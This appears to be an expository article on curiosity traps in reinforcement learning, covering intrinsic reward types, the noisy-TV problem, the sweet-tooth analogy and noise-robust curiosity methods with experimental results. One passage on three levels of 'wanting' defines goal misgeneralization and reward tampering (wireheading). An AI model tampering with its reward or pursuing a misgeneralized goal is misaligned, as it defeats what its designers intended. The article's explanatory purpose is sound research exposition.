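# Curiosity traps and the failure of intrinsic drives outside the environment that selected them

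## Drives, fitness and the environments in which drives are selected

An intrinsic drive is a built-in tendency to seek something, such as novelty or control, for its own sake. Curiosity, the most familiar example, does not require a large brain. Bumblebees will roll small balls about without any reward (Belikov, 2026, *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). Since the early 1990s, researchers have also programmed such drives into learning machines. The benefit of an intrinsic drive is usually indirect. An animal that pokes at a strange object gets no food from it today, but it may learn something that helps it find food next month.

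Whether a drive ever helps an agent depends on the environment. A drive's selection environment is the range of situations in which evolution, a search program or an engineer chose or tuned it. Outside that range, the same drive can lead an agent into a curiosity trap, a state or activity that keeps rewarding the agent by the drive's own measure but does not serve the drive's original purpose.

### Task reward and intrinsic reward

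Most formal work on the subject uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, and receives from its environment a new state and a number, the reward. In a video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the action a move of the joystick, and the reward any change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Learning changes the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks a reward t steps in the future to γᵗ of its value.

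The task reward, which much of the literature calls extrinsic reward, is what the environment or the designer gives for doing the task. Often it comes too rarely to learn from. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, gives the example of a robot with a camera and an arm that earns reward only for grasping and lifting an object. A robot that moves at random will almost never lift anything, so it will almost never receive the reward. An intrinsic reward, which implements an intrinsic drive, gives the agent something to learn from when task reward is rare. The agent computes this reward from its own observations and learning.

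*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) classes hunger as an extrinsic motivation because it drives the animal towards food. Hunger arises inside the animal, so "intrinsic" here does not mean "inside the body". Baldassarre also distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic motivations by timing. Hunger goes away after a meal and comes back, and the meal is useful at once. Curiosity about an object tends to go away for good once the agent has learned about it, and the knowledge becomes useful only later, if at all. This delay makes it hard to measure how well an intrinsic drive works.

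Most systems simply add the two rewards:

r = r_task + β·r_int

The coefficient β, which is zero or greater, sets how much intrinsic reward counts relative to task reward. With β = 0.1, ten units of intrinsic reward count as much as one unit of task reward. With β = 0, the agent ignores novelty. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which an engineer fixes β by hand and the results depend heavily on the choice. A fixed β also gives novelty the same weight in every state, so two equally new rooms yield the same intrinsic reward even if only one leads anywhere useful.

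With β above zero, the best policy for the sum may not be the best policy for the task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, built a small grid game to show this. The agent earned one point for every time step it spent at a spot at the top of the map. A corridor at the bottom contained red dots, which the program moved to random places at the start of each episode, so they kept producing novelty throughout training. Agents that learned from the sum were worse at reaching the spot than agents that learned from task reward alone.

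On 61 Atari games, the same kind of bonus made almost no difference on balance. Chen and colleagues estimated a 0.49 probability that it improved on plain task reward, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52. But it had large effects in both directions in individual games. It helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare, and hurt in James Bond.

A bonus does not always change which policy is best. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves that on one task a bonus of any weight leaves the best policies unchanged. The agent has to reproduce a dictated sequence token by token, and each correct token prolongs the run. The bonus depends only on what the agent has observed so far, so the agent can collect more of it only by getting more tokens right. If the task reward arrives only at the end, the proof also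 requires the discount factor γ to exceed (k − 1)/k for a sequence of k tokens. Otherwise, discounting over the longer run would outweigh the value of the extra token. The proof does not establish how fast a learning algorithm will find the best policy. But it does show that a bonus is safe when earning it and doing the task are the same activity, which they were not in the red-dot corridor.

### What the agent can be curious about

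Intrinsic rewards differ in what they measure, and the measure determines what can trap the agent. Five recur in the literature.

- A novelty bonus is intrinsic reward for states the agent has seen rarely or never. The simplest version counts visits to each state and pays less as the count rises.
- Prediction-error curiosity pays according to how badly the agent's model predicted the next observation. If the model f forecasts the next state from state s and action a, and the state that follows is s′, the reward is the distance ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖.
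- Learning progress pays for improvement in the predictions instead of for their error. A common approximation takes the error before the model learns from an observation and subtracts the error afterwards.
- Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions, between the beliefs after the observation and the beliefs before it.
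- Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. Formally it is the largest mutual information between action and next state that any choice of action probabilities can produce. An agent in an open grid cell with four moves, each leading to a different cell, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of it. An agent with walls on all four sides has none.

Learning can reduce only some kinds of unpredictability. The uncertainty in a fair coin toss is irreducible, so an agent's prediction error stays high for as long as it keeps tossing. The standard example in the literature is the noisy TV, a source of unpredictable observations that a curious agent can watch or trigger indefinitely. The agent's learning progress falls to zero there because its predictions never improve.

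The phrase "information gain" has two uses. Belikov works out the case of a fair die, where the agent gains ln 6, or about 1.79 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), from seeing which face is up after each throw. An agent rewarded for information about the current state of the world can go on throwing dice forever, while one rewarded for information about how the die works stops receiving reward once it is confident that the die is fair.

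Empowerment has the opposite weakness, since it attracts an agent to things it can control. Belikov imagines an agent that stays with a switch because the switch has a great many settings, and thinks that redesigning the agent alone is unlikely to rid any information-based reward of all such traps. On this view, scarcity limits the damage in nature. Even people with a gaming addiction eventually have to stop and eat. If that is right, a drive can look well designed in the environment that selected it because something else there, such as hunger, keeps interrupting it.

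### Outer objective, reward and policy

When we say that an agent "wants" something, we can mean any of three things. The first is the outer objective, which is what the designer or the selection process scores, such as task success or reproductive fitness. The second is the reward the agent learns from. The third is the set of goals or habits that the agent's policy acquires during learning. These can align for a long time without being the same.

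An outer loop connects the outer objective to the reward by searching over reward functions or learning rules. The search can be evolutionary or gradient-based, and it scores each candidate on the outer objective after an agent has learned with it. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the natural version, in which animals pursue their innate rewards over a lifetime in the inner loop, while mutation and natural selection set the next generation's reward functions in the outer loop. A reward function counts as aligned with evolution when maximising it also maximises the animal's fitness. Satinder Singh and colleagues formally defined the best reward function for a given fitness function.

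Most artificial systems have no such loop, and an engineer writes the reward instead. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) draw this contrast in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. They distinguish the goal across generations, which is to survive long enough to replicate, from the goals an organism pursues within its life, such as moving towards food or keeping its temperature steady. They also argue that evolution does not maximise a fixed objective, because organisms need only do well enough to persist. The term "outer objective" therefore describes an engineered search more accurately than it does natural selection.

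An outer loop can select for curiosity even though curiosity brings no immediate advantage. Aubret and colleagues give the standard explanation that curiosity leads to skills, which bring the advantage. But an outer loop scores only results in the selection environment, so two reward functions that produce equally successful agents there get the same score, however much those agents' results would differ elsewhere.

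The step from reward to policy is separate. A dog that has often heard a bell before its dinner comes to find the bell rewarding, and psychologists call the bell a secondary reward. Baldassarre warns against confusing secondary rewards with intrinsic ones, because the dog acquires its interest in the bell by association, whereas an intrinsic drive generates value of its own without any such history. As with the dog, an agent can learn to value something nobody put into the reward. In a house where the same bell is the doorbell, the dog may run to it with great skill and get nothing. This is called misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new setting competently pursues something that matched the intended goal only in the old one. In reward tampering, also called wireheading, the agent changes the reward signal or its inputs instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

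### A taste for sugar

The human preference for sweetness is an everyday example. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe it as a rule to eat sweet food as soon as it is available. This was a good rule where food was scarce, because sweetness marked calorie-rich foods like ripe fruit, which might be gone the next day. Reed and McDaniel (2006), in *The Human Sweet Tooth*, add that sweetness also signalled safety, since sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. Apart from honey, highly concentrated sweet foods are new to the human diet. The preference appears to be innate, since newborns show it in their facial expressions and in how they suck.

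Of the three levels, reproductive fitness is the outer objective, the pleasure of sweetness is the reward, and a habit of buying a fizzy drink every afternoon is part of the policy. Refined sugar separates the reward from the objective by making sweetness cheap and concentrated. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that 9% of children and 19% of adults in the United Kingdom keep within the recommended intake of free sugars. Calorie-free sweeteners also separate the two, because they deliver the taste without the energy it used to predict, as *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* describes. Antifreeze (ethylene glycol) is both sweet and poisonous, and it causes a large share of fatal accidental poisonings in dogs.

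The sugar example has limits. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that a mismatch with past scarcity is not enough to explain unhealthy eating. Reed and McDaniel also describe a group of people whose liking for a sugar solution rises with its concentration up to a point and then falls. Tooth decay and diabetes harm health, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of surviving children. The antifreeze case is the clearest example of reduced fitness, because a dog that dies from drinking it can't reproduce again.

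For a problem to count as evolutionary mismatch, Yong and colleagues also require that it involve conditions different from those in which selection shaped the trait. Anxiety in the face of a real threat does not qualify because, although unpleasant, it is an evolved system working normally.

### Three ways for a drive to fail

An agent might watch a noisy TV and neglect its task for any of three reasons, and its behaviour on that one occasion will not show which.

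The drive may have a latent flaw, one that was present from the start but harmless until the environment contained a trigger. Prediction-error curiosity has such a flaw because its formula, ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖, does not distinguish errors the agent could learn to avoid from errors it could not. This does no harm in a maze with fixed walls, where every error is learnable. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes experiments in which a television placed in such a maze badly slowed learning, though some agents still eventually found the task reward. Evidence for a latent flaw can begin with a derivation of the trap from the definition of the reward. An experiment then adds the trigger and leaves the rest of the environment unchanged. If the agent gets stuck, and recovers when the trigger is removed, there is good evidence that the drive has the flaw.

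A mistuned drive has settings that suit one set of environments and fail in another. The weight β is a small example. When Chen and colleagues set it so that the intrinsic and task rewards were about equal in size, play improved substantially in James Bond and got worse in Yars' Revenge. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* examines this problem in intrinsic rewards selected by a search program.

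To show that a drive is mistuned, researchers need to record the environment in which it was selected and show that it did better there than the alternatives, including plain task reward. They then need to show that it does worse than those alternatives in the new environment. As a control, they should also repeat the selection in the new environment to see whether it produces a different drive that succeeds. If it does not, the new environment may just be harder for every agent.

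The sweet tooth plausibly has both faults. Sweetness is an imperfect sign of calories and safety, since antifreeze, for example, tastes sweet but is poisonous. The right strength for the appetite also depends on how much sugar is available, so a strength that suits one environment can be wrong in another.

The remaining possibility is an acquired goal, meaning that the policy itself has come to pursue exploration regardless of the current reward. This is the hardest of the three to establish. Baldassarre observes that novelty bonuses fade as the world becomes familiar and so tend not to affect the final policy. Exploration should therefore, by default, decline with the bonus. An obvious test is to set the intrinsic reward to zero, but an agent that keeps wandering for a while may only be slow to unlearn, or may be moving at random without pursuing anything.

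Better evidence that a policy has exploration as a goal, and not just a habit, would come from testing it in an unfamiliar environment when it can no longer learn. Suppose it passes up easy task reward to reach unexplored places, finds another route when a door is shut, and turns to the task once nothing is left to explore. A goal would explain this pattern better than a habit, because the policy adapts its actions to keep exploring.

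## A curious agent and a television in a maze

Schmidhuber proposed prediction-error curiosity and raised the main objection to it at nearly the same time. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller, which chooses actions, and a world model, which predicts what the controller will observe next. Schmidhuber proposed to reward the controller whenever the prediction was wrong, so that it would seek out situations the model handled badly. As the model learned from them, its errors would shrink and so would the reward. The controller would then get "bored" and move on to something the model could not yet predict.

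This works as long as the model can learn to predict everything the agent encounters. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that in a partly random environment the controller will keep seeking out the random parts, and proposed rewarding learning progress instead. He tested this in a simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. He compared the new reward only with random exploration, so the experiment did not measure how badly the older reward would have done in the same world.

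The television example came later. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) takes Schmidhuber's (2010) example of a screen showing white noise and adds another, in which an agent watches leaves moving in a breeze. The leaves have no effect on the agent, but their positions are so hard to predict that it would stay curious about them indefinitely. The paper calls this an "artificial curiosity trap". *End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses "curiosity traps" for the problem of unpredictable objects in general.

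Pathak and colleagues tried to keep the leaves out of the prediction. They trained a neural network to infer from two successive views which action the agent had taken between them. This task doesn't require the network to record anything that the agent's actions don't affect, so its description of the scene should omit leaves and static. The agent earned curiosity reward only for errors in predicting this reduced description.

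In one test of the method, white noise replaced 40% of the agent's view in a 3D maze. The agent still achieved a perfect score, while an agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. Neither agent could control the noise, but an agent with a remote control can change the picture on a television. That change helps the network identify which action the agent took, so training would tend to keep the screen in the network's description of the scene.

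### Why noise keeps paying

Several of the same researchers tested the television case a year later. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave their agent this reward at each time t:

r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t)

Here x_t is the picture the agent sees, a_t is its action, and φ is a neural network that condenses a picture into a list of numbers, called its features. The probability that the agent's model assigned to the features that came next is p. The whole quantity is called surprisal. With natural logarithms, the reward is 0 for an outcome the model gave a 100% chance, 0.69 for a 50% chance, and 4.6 for a 1% chance.

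In practice, Burda and colleagues had the model f make a single forecast of the next features and used the squared error:

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

This equals surprisal, apart from an added constant and a fixed scale factor, if the model's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width.

Now suppose the model becomes perfect, so that its probabilities are the true ones. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, it comes up a fraction pᵢ of the time and pays −log pᵢ when it does. The expected reward is therefore

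Σᵢ pᵢ · (−log pᵢ)

which is the entropy of the transition, the standard measure of how unpredictable it is. A door that always opens has zero entropy, so a perfect model earns the agent nothing there. A television that jumps to one of 30 equally likely channels has an entropy of log 30, and pays about 3.4 at every press.

While the model is still imperfect, the expected reward is the entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Learning reduces the divergence but not the entropy, so an agent that maximises this reward will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy, as Burda and colleagues note. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the agent has to predict which channel comes next, and it will usually be wrong even if it has already seen every programme.

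A small example with squared error as the reward shows how long this takes. If a fair coin is coded as 0 for tails and 1 for heads, the best forecast is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so every toss gives a reward of 0.5² = 0.25 for ever. In a room that the agent can learn, suppose the squared error starts at 1 and falls by 10% with each visit. The fourteenth visit gives 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.254, slightly more than a toss, but the fifteenth gives 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.229, so from then on the coin gives more. The room's total reward can never exceed 10, which the coin's total reaches after 40 tosses.

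A new room still gives more reward than the coin at first, so a curious agent might explore a whole maze before it settled down to tossing, but a long walk to the room can cancel this advantage. The room yields about 7.7 over its first 14 visits, 4.2 more than the 3.5 from 14 tosses. Suppose that a visit, a toss and a step of walking all take the same time. For each step through places it already knows, the agent then gives up one toss, or 0.25. If the walk to the room and back takes 17 steps, the agent gives up 4.25, so it collects more by staying with the coin. Engineers add curiosity for tasks like finding a distant prize in a maze, and a nearby source of noise does the most damage in these same tasks.

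A curious agent can get trapped even without true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, a model too simple for its environment, or an environment that the agent can only partly see can leave prediction errors that never go away, and the agent is rewarded for those errors too.

### The television experiment

Burda and colleagues built a maze of nine rooms in Unity, a program for making video games. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forwards, turn its view 15 degrees to the left or right, or do nothing. It received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal, so they had no reward to learn from. Agents that also received curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

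The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, both with features like those Pathak and colleagues had designed and with features from a network with random, untrained weights. When the runs were long enough, though, agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. They were still receiving task reward as well as curiosity reward, so an agent that stumbled on the goal often enough had an incentive to leave the television.

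The experiment is good evidence of a latent flaw in the drive, because the trap follows from the formula and the researchers compared the same maze with and without the trigger. They did not test whether agents that had already learned to watch the television would recover if it were removed. The experiment also does not give a reliable estimate of how often agents escape, since most of the curves in the study average only three training runs.

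### Firing at walls

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, call this behaviour "couch-potato". They write that the agent in the television experiment switches channels forever, which is a stronger claim than Burda and colleagues made. They also found a similar trap that nobody had designed. They were training agents in DMLab, a set of 3D environments, to find goals in mazes generated afresh for each run. DMLab's standard controls include a button that fires a laser-like gadget. Firing it was useless for this task, but the agents with prediction-error curiosity (the method of Pathak and colleagues) learned to keep firing until they ran out of ammunition.

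Savinov and Lillicrap think the effect of a shot on a wall is predictable in theory, but that predicting it requires a deeper knowledge of physics than such an agent has. If so, the agent's limited model is enough to create the trap, without any randomness.

Savinov and colleagues removed the task reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. Agents with prediction-error curiosity scored 72, while agents with no reward of any kind scored 191, so curiosity made exploration worse than no drive at all. The curious agents' coverage rose early in training, then declined as firing came to dominate their behavior.

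Removing the fire button barely helped, with scores of 87 against 217. After watching videos of these runs, the researchers suspected that the agents were instead getting stuck near walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most and so causes the largest errors.

Savinov and colleagues proposed a different bonus based on memory. The agent stores views from the current run and earns a bonus only when a separate network estimates that a new view is more than a few steps away from the stored ones. A new channel is always one button press away from the old one, so changing channels should earn nothing. With this bonus and no task reward, the agents scored 475 for coverage.

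They then tested all the agents with a television of their own. It filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view and moved with the agent. In some versions the agent had a button that replaced the picture with a random one from a fixed set of animal photographs. In others the screen showed visual noise, which changed either at every step or only when the agent pressed the button. The table gives average scores over 30 training runs in the harder of two mazes. The agent earned 10 points each time it reached the goal, which it could do repeatedly within two minutes.

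| Agent | No television | 3 photographs | 30 photographs | Constant noise | Noise on command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| With prediction-error curiosity | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| With memory-based bonus | 24.7 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| With memory-based bonus, network retrained during learning | 40.5 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |

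The agent with no curiosity is the baseline. In the easier maze, its score fell from 27.0 to between 8.5 and 11.6 when the television was on. Random pictures over a quarter of the screen apparently make the task harder for any agent, so not all of the curious agents' losses are due to curiosity.

The two effects are easier to tell apart in the harder maze. There the television reduced the score of the agent without curiosity by at most about 30%, and that of the agent with prediction-error curiosity by between about half and two thirds. The curious agent had scored slightly higher without the television, by a margin well within the variation between runs, but it scored lower once the television was added.

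Some of that disadvantage may come from poor tuning. Savinov and colleagues chose the size of each bonus in a maze without a television and reused it elsewhere. The agent with no bonus did better with the television on, so a smaller bonus would probably have done less harm.

The memory-based bonus kept its lead in every version, but the television also affected it. Its performance also depended on where its network had been trained. When Savinov and colleagues trained the network in a single room with unchanging wall textures and then used it in the mazes, coverage without task reward was only 43 and the score in the harder maze was 0.8, both far below those of an agent with no bonus. Networks trained in two other environments, which were more similar to the mazes, transferred reasonably well. These results are for agents from 2018, and researchers have since designed other curiosity signals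 to ignore noise.

### Where curiosity raised the score

Most of the study by Burda and colleagues is about how well curiosity works, and the television maze takes up only a small part. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games and Super Mario Bros., and in most of these experiments the agents received no task reward. They also withheld the signal that marks the end of a game, so an agent's only incentive to avoid dying was that death returned it to a familiar starting point.

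In 75% of the Atari games, a purely curious agent using the features designed by Pathak and colleagues scored higher than an agent acting at random. With the random features, it did so in 70% of the games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

Breakout shows how this can happen. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and each brick is worth points. As the agent removes bricks, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and harder to predict. If the agent loses its last life, the wall returns to its original state, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore keeps the ball in play and knocks out bricks, as a player trying to score would.

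In Pong, the curious agent's games grew longer while its score levelled off, which Burda and colleagues took to mean that it was maximising bounces instead of points. When they let curious agents control both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator, which began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the controls. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than one acting at random.

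Burda and colleagues built the television maze because they had not seen the noise trap in any of their experiments on games. They suggest that curiosity succeeded in games partly because of how people design them. Designers lead the player from one new thing to the next and usually put the points along that route, so an agent that looks for novelty will tend to collect points. If this is right, the same curiosity reward would do less well in an environment that nobody had designed for a player.

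The study did not test this explanation directly, but results from other experiments fit it. Savinov and colleagues ran prediction-error curiosity in a fixed maze from VizDoom, another 3D environment, where the agent could only move forwards and turn. It learned to reach the goal every time, even from the most distant starting room. In the DMLab mazes, where the layout and textures changed with every run and the agent could fire a useless gadget, agents given the same kind of reward explored less than agents given none. But those mazes differed from VizDoom in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in results is due to design.

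The 75% figure is also easy to overrate because it compares curiosity with random play, which is a low standard. Chen and colleagues' agents already received task reward, and adding a bonus made almost no difference on balance. Burda and colleagues ran a small test of adding curiosity to task reward in five games where points are rare. It raised the average score in four, but they did only three training runs per setting and did not consider the overall difference large.

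Curiosity can fail even in a designed game, without any noise to trap the agent. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, then tried it on later levels. On the second level, further training with curiosity helped a great deal. On the third, the agent did fairly well with what it had already learned, covering an average distance of 319, but further training with curiosity reduced this to 97.5. The agent could not get past a certain point, and everything before that point was already familiar, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly deteriorated.

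## Curiosity signals designed to ignore noise

A prediction can be wrong because the outcome was random or because the agent has not yet learned the rule behind it, and the agent can't tell which from a single error. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard formula that splits expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the irreducible part. Bias is the average error that persists because the model is the wrong kind, for example one too simple for the physics of a shot hitting a wall. Variance is the error that comes from having seen too little, and a curious agent should look for it. The agent observes only the sum of the three, so every remedy needs an indirect way to isolate the useful part.

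### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward learning progress, the drop in the model's error once it has learned from an observation:

r = e_before − e_after

The best forecast for the coin in the previous section is 0.5. With that forecast, the squared error is 0.25 both before and after a toss, so an agent rewarded for reducing its error receives nothing. An agent that starts with a bad forecast, say 0.8 for heads, has an expected error of 0.25 + 0.3² = 0.34. It can receive a total reward of 0.09 while it corrects the forecast, and no more after that.

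The error in the room starts at 1 and falls by 10% a visit, so the first visit gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, the second gives 0.09, and the fourteenth gives about 0.025. The total reward from the room can never exceed 1, a tenth of its maximum under prediction-error curiosity, but the coin now gives no reward. An agent 17 steps away therefore loses no reward by leaving the coin and walking to the room, apart from the effect of discounting.

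Measuring progress is harder than the formula suggests. If the agent tosses the coin and then steps into a corridor it knows perfectly, its error drops from 0.25 to 0, although it has learned nothing. A crude measure that compared each error with the one before would reward this drop, and the agent could collect the reward repeatedly by going back and forth. *What Is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) discusses measures that avoid the problem by comparing errors from similar situations. How well these measures work depends on how well the agent can tell which situations are similar.

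An agent with a perfect measure of progress can still get stuck on an endless supply of learnable trivia. A machine next to the coin could play a new tune whenever the agent presses a button. The tunes are not random, and the agent really does learn them. Each is as easy to learn as the room, so its first playing gives a reward of 0.1. An agent that asks for a new tune every time gets 0.1 per step forever. The room gives the same reward on the first visit and less on every later one, so the agent has no reason to walk there.

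Forgetting makes this trap easier to build. If the agent's network forgets old tunes as it learns new ones, a short playlist is enough, because the agent can be rewarded for learning the same tune many times. Rewarding learning progress can also steer an agent away from a valuable subject. If the subject takes long study before any prediction improves, the agent gets no reward during that time, just as with the coin.

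### When the agent controls the noise

Most recent tests use noise that the agent can trigger itself, like the television with a remote control. This is arguably the hardest case. Static that fills the agent's view wherever it goes adds roughly the same reward to every action, so it can mask the useful part of the signal but does not favour any one behaviour. With a flickering screen in one room, the agent earns extra reward for being in that room, but it has to find the room and stay there. With a remote control, the agent can produce noise anywhere with a single action.

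The agent's choices also determine what data its model learns from. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) compared random pixels that covered a quarter of all frames with pixels that appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. In the first case, the agent was guaranteed a clear view of the world 75% of the time. In the second, an agent that kept triggering the noise collected almost no clean data from which to learn about anything else.

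Self-triggered noise has trapped methods that researchers had expected to resist it. One is random network distillation, in which a network learns to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights, and the copying error is the agent's reward. The fixed network always produces the same output for a given picture, so in principle the agent has no irreducible uncertainty to exploit. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a tiled grey photograph. Both random network distillation and the features designed by Pathak and colleagues did well without this action and poorly with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suspect that random network distillation gets trapped when the supply of new pictures is large, because the agent never finishes learning the copying task, even though it is learnable in theory.

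### Subtracting the predicted noise

The aleatoric mapping agents of Mavor-Parker and colleagues take their name from "aleatoric uncertainty", the usual technical term for irreducible uncertainty. Their network makes two forecasts. One is the next observation ŝ, and the other is the variance σ̂², which is how far the network expects the observation to scatter around that forecast. The reward subtracts the expected scatter from the actual error. For an observation made up of D numbers, such as pixels, it is

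r = (1/D) · Σⱼ [ (sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² − η·σ̂ⱼ² ]

where η sets how heavily to count the predicted variance. For the coin, a trained network forecasts 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. With η = 1 the toss pays 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In Mario and Space Invaders the researchers used η = 2, at which a toss would pay −0.25, so that the agent would actively avoid coins.

The weakness lies in how the network learns the variance. Its training loss for each forecast, leaving out a tuning weight, is

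½ · (s − ŝ)²/σ̂² + ½ · log σ̂²

For a given squared error, this is smallest when σ̂² equals that error, whatever caused it. Suppose the agent's squared error is 0.8 when it enters the learnable room. If the variance forecast reaches 0.8 before the main forecast improves, the reward vanishes even though there is plenty left to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation between noise and learnable error. They add that variance estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar states, where a curious agent spends its time.

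The experiments were nevertheless encouraging. In grid mazes of four and six rooms, an otherwise useless "done" action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error explored far fewer states when this action was available, but the aleatoric mapping agent was almost unaffected. In Mario and Space Invaders, the aleatoric mapping agent was also the best of the four methods when the photographs were switched on. When they were switched off, it roughly matched plain pixel prediction and did worse than the two methods that the photographs had trapped.

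The researchers chose the settings for the grid mazes based on performance both with and without the television's noise, so the television was part of the selection environment. The result shows that engineers can build a drive that avoids a trap they know about, which is easier than building one that avoids traps nobody has thought of.

### Explaining an outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues base curiosity on whether an outcome makes sense in hindsight rather than whether the agent could have predicted it. In their example, you bet that a hidden die shows 6 and lose. You could not have foreseen the loss, but you can infer that the die showed a number from 1 to 5, which explains the loss under the rules, so another bet would teach you nothing about how the game works.

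Their agent has a network that looks at a completed step and produces a summary z, meant to hold whatever was unpredictable about it. A second network f then tries to reconstruct the outcome from the state, the action and z. The reward, averaged over outcomes, is

r = (1/λ) · ‖x_{t+1} − f(x_t, a_t, z)‖² + log [ p(z | x_t, a_t) / p(z) ]

The coefficient λ sets the balance between the terms. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, which falls to zero only if z contains everything unpredictable about the outcome. This term would be useless on its own, because z could copy the outcome and the error would always be zero. The right-hand term prevents this by measuring how much z depends on the state and the action. True noise does not depend on them, so any dependence means that z contains something the agent could have predicted.

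Suppose the agent in the betting game bets half the time on 6, which loses with probability 5/6, and half the time on odd numbers, which lose with probability 1/2. An agent that does not know the rules might use "I lost" as its summary. This reconstructs the result perfectly, but losing is more common after a bet on 6, so the summary depends on the action and a bet on 6 earns about 0.07 nats. Once the agent has learned the rules, it can use the number on the die instead. The bet does not affect the roll, so both terms are zero and the agent loses interest.

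Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for small enough λ, this reward is at least the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real world's behaviour and the agent's model of it. They also prove that the reward falls to zero at the best possible settings of the networks, provided the networks can represent the world. A network too simple to infer what happened would leave a permanent reconstruction error, and the agent would keep earning reward for it.

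One experiment compared BYOL-Explore, a strong agent with prediction-error curiosity, with a version that added hindsight. Both explored a small maze with four checkpoints and no task reward. Without noise, both reached all four. When blocks in the maze moved at random, BYOL-Explore got little further than the second checkpoint. When doing nothing brought up a screen of random pixels, it kept choosing to do nothing. The hindsight version did as well in both noisy settings as it did without noise. These results come from three training runs per setting.

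In Montezuma's Revenge the noise came from "sticky actions", a standard modification that sometimes repeats the player's previous action. BYOL-Explore made almost no progress without task reward, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did equally well. The hindsight version also scored higher in most of the ten Atari games considered hardest to explore, though with only one run per game.

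### Learning progress with two networks

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to Schmidhuber's idea, partly because of evidence that people track their own learning progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, has one network that predicts the next observation and another that predicts how large the error would have been before the latest update. If ε is the logarithm of the mean squared error, the reward is

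r = (expected ε before the update) − (actual ε after the update)

Luck could make an old model look better or worse than a new one on a single toss of an unusual coin. Using the old model's expected error reduces this problem. The researchers show that comparing single errors can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

With the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportional drop in error rather than the absolute drop. In the room, a fall from 1 to 0.9 and a fall from 0.01 to 0.009 both give a reward of −log 0.9, or about 0.105. As long as each visit cuts the error by 10%, the reward stays the same, so an agent could spend a long time perfecting forecasts that are already good enough. In practice, remaining noise usually stops the error from shrinking indefinitely.

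Hou and colleagues assume that noise follows a bell curve and prove that their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. Under a further technical condition, they also prove that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The lower bound does not guarantee that a more informative observation always earns a larger reward, although they describe the relationship as monotone.

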